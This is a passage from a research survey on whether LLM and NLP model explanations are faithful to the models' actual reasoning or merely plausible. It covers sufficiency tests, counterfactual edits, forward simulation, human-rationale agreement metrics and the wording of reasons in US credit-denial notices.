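*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation can also change the decision. The explanation may then be accurate for the answer the model gave but not for the one it would have given if it hadn't been asked to explain.

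### Sufficient for which inputs?

The model has access to more than the explanation, so a sufficiency test can fail and is informative again. But deleting everything outside the explanation makes no sense when the explanation is new text rather than part of the input. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) instead considers other inputs that could have the same explanation. If the explanation is sufficient, the model's average output over these inputs should match its output on the original input.

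The result of a sufficiency test depends on which inputs the tester includes. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a model flags a card payment as fraud because the amount is high and the location is far from the cardholder's home. Suppose the model gives such payments a fraud probability of .95, except at hotels, where it gives .40. If hotels make up 2% of these payments, the average probability is .94, and the explanation is nearly sufficient for a flagged payment at a shop. If they make up half, the average is .675, and the explanation is clearly insufficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever a model's output can vary among inputs with the same explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

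They therefore let the model supply the inputs. Their test, SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency), has four steps:

1. The model answers the original question and explains its answer.
2. The model receives the explanation and writes alternative inputs that would fit it.
3. The model answers each alternative input.
4. The tester compares these answers with the original one.

This should be a favourable test, because the alternatives come from the model's own beliefs about what the explanation implies. Nguyen and colleagues still found the explanations generally insufficient. Scores were only weakly correlated with the model's size, accuracy or uncertainty. The researchers could predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal states, which suggests developers might be able to detect insufficient explanations.

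A poor SCSuff score can have other causes, however. The model may be bad at inventing inputs that fit an explanation. And an explanation meant to be read with its question, like the one about hamburgers, fits many unrelated inputs. The test measures whether the explanation alone determines the answer, but an explanation can be faithful without doing so.

*The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) uses "sufficiency" in a different sense, to mean an explanation's ability to justify the correct answer. An explanation can do that even if it didn't lead the model to its answer.

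### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

Another approach is to change the input and check whether the explanation reflects the effect. Siegel and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into each question and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. An older test measures only what share of the words that change the answer are mentioned in the explanation. A model can get a perfect score on that test by repeating the whole question in its explanation. Siegel and colleagues instead measure the correlation between whether a word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

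Suppose 100 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer. A concise model's explanations mention 60 of these and 180 of the other 900, while a wordier model's mention 80 and 360. The older test's score, the share of answer-changing words mentioned, is higher for the wordier model (80% against 60%). The correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned is higher for the concise model (.28 against .24).

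The study tested 62 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on three datasets, with 20,000 insertions for each. Larger models generally gave more faithful explanations by this measure. Half of the models had extra training to follow instructions, and the other half imitated human explanations given as examples. Which half did better depended on the dataset, and much of the difference was due to the length of the explanations. Longer explanations mentioned more of the words that mattered, but also more of those that didn't.

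The test covers only single adjectives and adverbs, and it counts a word as mentioned even if the explanation describes it as irrelevant. It also misses a second sufficient reason, because adding "tedious" to a review that already contains "dull" may not change the answer.

A model can also propose the change itself. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) describe a model that rejects a job applicant and then edits the résumé so that it would recommend the applicant. The edit counts as a faithful explanation if the model recommends the applicant when it assesses the edited résumé in a new session. They found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation.

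A model can pass this test by rewriting most of the text, which reveals little about its reasons. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* found that models' edits usually changed their predictions but were far larger than necessary. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, models usually changed too little to alter the prediction.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For each question, they found a similar one that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to the similar question, with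 and without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer.

Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from .80 to .86, the normalised gain is .06 / .20 = 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, depending on the model. The conclusions were the same when the observers received the model's chain of thought instead of its explanation to the user.

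Any sensible explanation might produce a gain, even if the model has no special knowledge of itself, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better for all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the replacements still produced roughly 90% of the gain, so most of it didn't require access to the first model's internal states.

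Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it did not follow this plausible principle and chose to swerve and kill the men.

The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at editing a text to change their own prediction. These findings are compatible with the weak effect of size that Nguyen and colleagues found, because the tests measure different things: a larger model may be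 better at identifying an influential word or making an edit that changes its prediction, even if its explanations do not determine its answers.

### Quoted evidence

A prompted model can also explain its answer by quoting the input, so the explanation is again an extract. Elbakian and Carton asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label 300 documents from each of five datasets and quote the evidence. The models failed to return a valid quotation less than 5% of the time on three of the datasets. On the long medical articles in Evidence Inference, a version of GPT-4 failed 40% of the time and Gemini failed 25% of the time.

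Asking for evidence before the label did not generally improve accuracy over asking for the label first. With GPT-4, it lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 86.1% on MultiRC and from 87.0% to 83.3% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. With Gemini, the order made no significant difference.

Elbakian and Carton also found that the quotations agreed much better with human-marked evidence when the model's label was correct. On SciFact, GPT-4's agreement was .76 for correct labels and .11 for incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because when the correct label means there is no evidence to mark, a model that wrongly finds evidence gets an agreement of zero.

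Both models had the whole document when they chose a label, so the exclusion premise fails here too. Running the model again on only the quotations would restore the premise, and Elbakian and Carton tried something similar with human-marked passages. On Wikipedia comments, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 77.7% with the whole comment to 91.7% with the marked passages alone. But annotators mark passages only in comments that contain an attack, so an empty extract may have revealed the label. On MultiRC, accuracy fell from 89.3% with the whole passage to 82.7% with the marked sentences alone.

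## Can faithfulness be evaluated separately from plausibility?

Faithfulness can be evaluated separately from plausibility only in part. A tester can check whether an explanation is true of a model without asking whether people find it convincing, but must first decide what the explanation claims, and that depends on how people read it. Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature arises because researchers use "plausibility" to mean both that an explanation convinces readers and that readers understand it correctly.

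### Why approval is no evidence of faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They propose five guidelines:

- State whether an evaluation measures faithfulness or plausibility.
- Keep people's judgments of an explanation's quality out of faithfulness tests.
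- Keep human-provided correct answers out of them too, because a test must work for a model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.
- Hold models that claim to be inherently interpretable to the same standards as any others.
- Don't take better performance by users as a sign of faithfulness.

They support the last guideline with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and ignore the others, so their decisions improve even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model made its decisions.

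The fourth guideline applies directly to select-then-predict models, but testers can't follow it exactly because these models cannot fail one of the usual tests, the sufficiency score.

### Agreement with people and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues measured the faithfulness and plausibility of the same explanations. To measure agreement with people, they ranked the words of each text by importance and scored how close to the top the human-marked words were. The score is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. The table compares this score with averaged comprehensiveness on three datasets. Higher is better for both measures.

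| Importance method | BoolQ: agreement | BoolQ: compre&shy;hensiveness | CoS-E: agreement | CoS-E: compre&shy;hensiveness | FEVER: agreement | FEVER: compre&shy;hensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .525 | .010 | .606 | .080 | .235 | .037 |
| Gradients | .072 | .024 | .585 | .124 | .232 | .059 |
| LIME | .073 | .028 | .544 | .223 | .291 | .212 |
| Random | .074 | .000 | .594 | .072 | .244 | .034 |

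On BoolQ, attention matched human rationales far better than gradients did, but its comprehensiveness was lower. DeYoung and colleagues take such results as a sign that attention may give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

BoolQ is weak evidence for this, however. The classifier was poor (macro F1 of .471), and deleting words hardly affected its confidence, whichever method chose them. Attention also had slightly better sufficiency than gradients (.022 against .031, where lower is better), and random ordering had the best score, .005.

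The contrast is clearer on CoS-E, where LIME's agreement with people was lower than a random ordering's, but its comprehensiveness was three times as high and its sufficiency was also better (.143 against .224). On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME ranked first on all three measures. Plausible explanations can therefore be faithful, but agreement with people does not reliably show which explanations are.

Agreement is also an imprecise measure of plausibility, because people disagree about which words matter. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority, the average overlap was .871 on FEVER but .617 on BoolQ. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues against treating a single human explanation as the standard when a task allows several valid ones.

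### What the FRESH study measured

When a study leaves out the faithfulness scores for select-then-predict models, agreement with people may be the only measure of the extracts themselves. Jain and colleagues also ran the reader study described in the first section, in which people labelled texts after seeing only the extracts. They call a reader's ability to do this "sufficiency" but count it as plausibility.

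The same readers rated their confidence and how easy the extracts were to read, and these ratings did not always match their accuracy. Readers found continuous extracts from Lei and colleagues' model easier to read than human rationales (4.17 against 3.82 out of 5), but labelled fewer reviews correctly from them (88% against 99%). On MultiRC, readers were less accurate with that model's continuous extracts than with random passages (57% against 65%), but about equally confident (2.90 and 2.85 out of 4).

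Jain and colleagues compared readers' answers with the correct label, not with the model's prediction. Suppose FRESH labels a negative review "positive" and shows an extract full of complaints. A reader who answers "negative" counts as right, even though the extract misled them about the model's prediction. The study therefore measures how much people can learn about the film from an extract. They don't present it as evidence of faithfulness, and they conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can occur together but need not.

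In another test, forward simulation, people guess the model's output from the input and the explanation. Researchers disagree about what this measures. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among existing approaches to faithfulness, and Mayne and colleagues used a related test to evaluate faithfulness. But the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations in its discussion of plausibility, and the UNIREX study uses forward simulation to measure plausibility.

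### Training for both at once

In UNIREX, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues treat faithfulness and plausibility as separate goals and train for both. A classifier reads the full text, and an extractor gives each word an importance score. Training lowers

cost = classification error + α × faithfulness error + β × plausibility error

The faithfulness error falls when the classifier does well with only the top-scoring words and badly without them. The plausibility error falls when the extractor's scores match the words people marked. The weights α and β set the balance between the two errors.

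Choosing the top-scoring words is an all-or-nothing step, so the faithfulness error cannot directly correct the extractor. If the two components are separate networks, the extractor learns only to choose the words people would choose, while the classifier learns to depend on those the extractor marks. UNIREX thus makes a human-like explanation more faithful by changing the model to fit it. This method is legitimate for a new model, but it can't explain one already in use.

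Training the model to imitate human explanations was not enough for high faithfulness. On SST, a version trained only for accuracy and plausibility had a comprehensiveness of .142 and a sufficiency of .255. Adding the faithfulness error to the training objective improved these to .319 and .167, while accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 93.8%. Some of this improvement is expected, because the objective contains nearly the same measures.

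Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues also trained classifiers to depend on fixed sets of words, either the words people had marked or all the words they had left unmarked. Comprehensiveness was .232 for the marked words and .242 for the unmarked words, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Sufficiency, where lower is better, was .249 for the marked words and .357 for the unmarked words. An explanation can therefore score high on comprehensiveness even if it picks out exactly the words people left unmarked.

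Their user study shows that highlights resembling human rationales can mislead readers. For the version of A2R trained on human rationales, readers usually guessed the predicted label wrong, yet their average confidence was 2.83 out of 4, the highest for any of the four trained systems. Their confidence averaged 2.77 for a version of UNIREX whose predicted label they guessed correctly 83.6% of the time. A2R's highlights imitated human reasons for the correct label, but the model often predicted the other one.

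Once readers learned the predicted label, they rated A2R's highlights the worst match, at 2.97 out of 5. So agreement with human rationales had failed to measure either plausibility or faithfulness. But there were only five readers, and they often disagreed with each other.

### What sufficiency measures for a human rationale

Rationales marked by people are plausible almost by definition. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether sufficiency scores show if such rationales are also useful to a model, using six datasets and four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters (*Learning from Sufficient Rationales*). A low score means that the classifier hardly needs the rest of the text. They expected low scores to go with correct predictions, and with rationales that helped when they trained the models to direct attention to the marked words.

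The results did not support this. For the BERT model trained on rationales, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the highest-scoring tenth of texts than on the lowest-scoring tenth in the task where rationale training had helped most, and 15 points higher in the task where it had helped least. The differences were 75 and 38 points for GPT-Neo, but only 9 and 4 for Pythia. ModernBERT showed almost no difference on one task and a small difference in the opposite direction on the other.

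Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues illustrate the score with the probability of the correct label. On that definition, a text can score .6 only if the original classifier gives the correct label a probability of at least .6 from the full text, and so predicts it correctly. A score of −.6 requires a probability of at most .4, so on a two-label task the prediction must be wrong.

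Kamp and colleagues conclude that the sufficiency score reflects the influence of the unmarked words and propose renaming it "contextual impact". A rationale that contains everything a person would need can score poorly if the classifier relies on a shortcut elsewhere in the text. This fits what Carton and colleagues found for human rationales. It also supports evaluating faithfulness separately from plausibility, because the score is evidence about how the classifier behaves, not about whether the annotator chose well.

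They also compared hate speech rationales that included every word marked by *any* annotator with rationales limited to words marked by all of them. The more inclusive rationales had better sufficiency for all four models and were mostly more useful in training. The extra words may have carried real evidence, but longer rationales also tend to get better sufficiency scores.

### A test needs a claim

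The evidence so far favours evaluating faithfulness separately from plausibility. But a faithfulness test compares an explanation with a model, and a highlight is only a set of words until someone interprets it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg therefore also consider how readers interpret highlights.

One of their examples is the neural module network, which answers a question by assembling a chain of small networks with descriptive names. Users can see the exact chain that the system ran. Yet other researchers called such explanations unfaithful when a component didn't behave as its name suggested. If a component named "count" actually responds to colour, for example, the displayed chain accurately records the steps, but anyone who trusts the name will misunderstand them.

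In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, such an explanation is faithful but not aligned with what people take it to mean. They broadly distinguish between readers who take highlighted words as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing all the information behind it, and readers who take them as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision that could also have rested on other words. The same two highlighted words can mislead the first group even when they are accurate as evidence.

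Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal, even as a way to rule out extracts made of punctuation. They argue that persuasion is an aim of the person giving an explanation, while the person receiving it wants to understand the decision. When the model is wrong, a system built to persuade makes the error harder to notice, and they compare this to the difference between an honest mistake and a lie. A user who understands the model's steps can decide whether they are sensible.

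Excluding readers entirely would cause the opposite problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the autoencoders described in the previous section could pass their reconstruction test in an invented language that people can't understand.

### Why standard scores rank explanations differently

Shanklin and colleagues develop the point about readers' expectations into a general account. They argue that "faithfulness" is underspecified because the definition everyone agrees on, that an explanation should represent the model's behaviour accurately, doesn't determine what a highlight means. It could mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, or that those words are enough to support it.

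They describe each evaluation by three choices:

faithfulness = A [ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Here ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ scores the model's response to each comparison ω, and A combines the scores, usually by averaging. The sufficiency score compares the original only with the extract alone, and is better when the model's probability is high. Comprehensiveness compares the original with the text left after removing the extract, and is better when the probability is low. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

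Their example has four features and a model that gives its predicted class a probability of 1 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the probability by .60, .15, .10 and .05. Three explanations assign different importance values, and each highlights its top two features. The first column of scores gives the average squared error of the importance values as predictions of those four drops.

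| Highlighted features | Squared error (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | .95 | .70 |
| 2 and 3 | .064 | .65 | .75 |
| 3 and 4 | .070 | .70 | .95 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but the model's probability is only .05 when it receives just features 1 and 2. The scores contain no measurement error, but they test different claims, so more precise measurement would not settle which explanation is best.

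Shanklin and colleagues distinguish this from a deeper disagreement about what makes an explanation accurate. One view could require that the model's computation run through the explanation, and another that the output change when the explanation is removed. In effect, DeYoung and colleagues apply the first standard to models that select an extract and the second to ordinary classifiers, which explains how they could leave out the scores for some models and regard them as essential for others. Shanklin and colleagues' formula covers only criteria that compare outputs, so it can't express claims about the order of steps, such as the claim that the selector chose the words before any part of the model determined the label.

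Sun likewise describes faithfulness tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. In their first paper, Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because an explanation is always an approximation and researchers who look long enough will find some failure. The two would rather know that a method is faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not another.

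### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to US lending, where the law narrows the choice. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Congress introduced the requirement in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination and partly so that applicants could improve their applications or correct mistakes. A reason that merely sounds acceptable could defeat both purposes, because it could hide a decision that depended on a protected characteristic.

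Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing these reasons. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in estimated risk among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. To calculate the shares, it switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's one at a time and averages each factor's effect over every possible order.

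The reference profile matters because a notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approved it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a profile close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo method allows such a profile, but its published example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor.

Interacting factors are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. If we add the factors one at a time in every possible order, a short history comes after heavy use in half of the orders and adds 4 points. In the other half it adds nothing, so its average share is 2, and the same is true of heavy use. A notice that gives the two largest factors as reasons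 would therefore list missed payments and enquiries.

But correcting either of the two interacting factors would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice would. If the record of heavy credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting supports a reference near the approval threshold but doesn't settle how to treat interactions.

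### Persuading readers and being read correctly

The studies in this section involve people in five different ways, only some of which concern persuasion.

| What people do | What the tester compares it with | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the words that justify the correct label | The model's highlight | The highlight resembles human reasons |
| Rate how well the highlight fits the prediction | Nothing | The highlight is convincing |
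| Label the text from the extract | The correct label | The extract contains evidence people can use |
| Guess the model's label for this text | The model's label | Readers can tell what the model predicted |
| Predict the model's label after a change to the text | The model's new label | Readers have drawn a correct conclusion about the model |

Jacovi and Goldberg's two papers conflict only if "plausibility" covers all five. Both papers define it as how convincing an explanation is, and neither treats it as evidence of faithfulness. The second adds that an explanation should not give readers false beliefs about the model. This is a different requirement from being convincing, since readers of A2R's highlights were both the most confident and the most often wrong.

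A tester can follow both papers by asking people what an explanation implies and checking their answer against the model's output. In the example of the film about Iran, the tester could show readers the highlighted word "disappointed" and ask which label the model would give if the film were about Hawaii. They would probably answer "negative", but the whole model outputs "positive" for the edited review. The explanation therefore fails without anyone having to judge whether it was convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights should fail too, because random words don't help readers predict the effect of an edit.

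Asking people to guess the model's label for the original text is a weaker check. In the UNIREX study, people who saw no highlights named the correct label for 92% of the sentences, so if a classifier is accurate, people can guess most of its labels without an explanation. Tests with edited texts also need a comparison group that sees no explanation, since readers may predict the new label from common sense.

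Researchers still disagree about whether users' reading of an explanation should determine what it claims. Jacovi and Goldberg want designers to start from what users will expect and build the model to match. Shanklin and colleagues agree that a test depends on what an explanation claims, but they infer the claim from the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that govern it. These approaches can lead to different readings of a credit notice. An applicant may take the listed reasons as the things to fix first, while the official interpretation doesn't require the lender to explain how or why each factor counted. The notice that omits heavy credit use could be accurate about each factor's share of the risk and still lead the applicant to correct the wrong entry.
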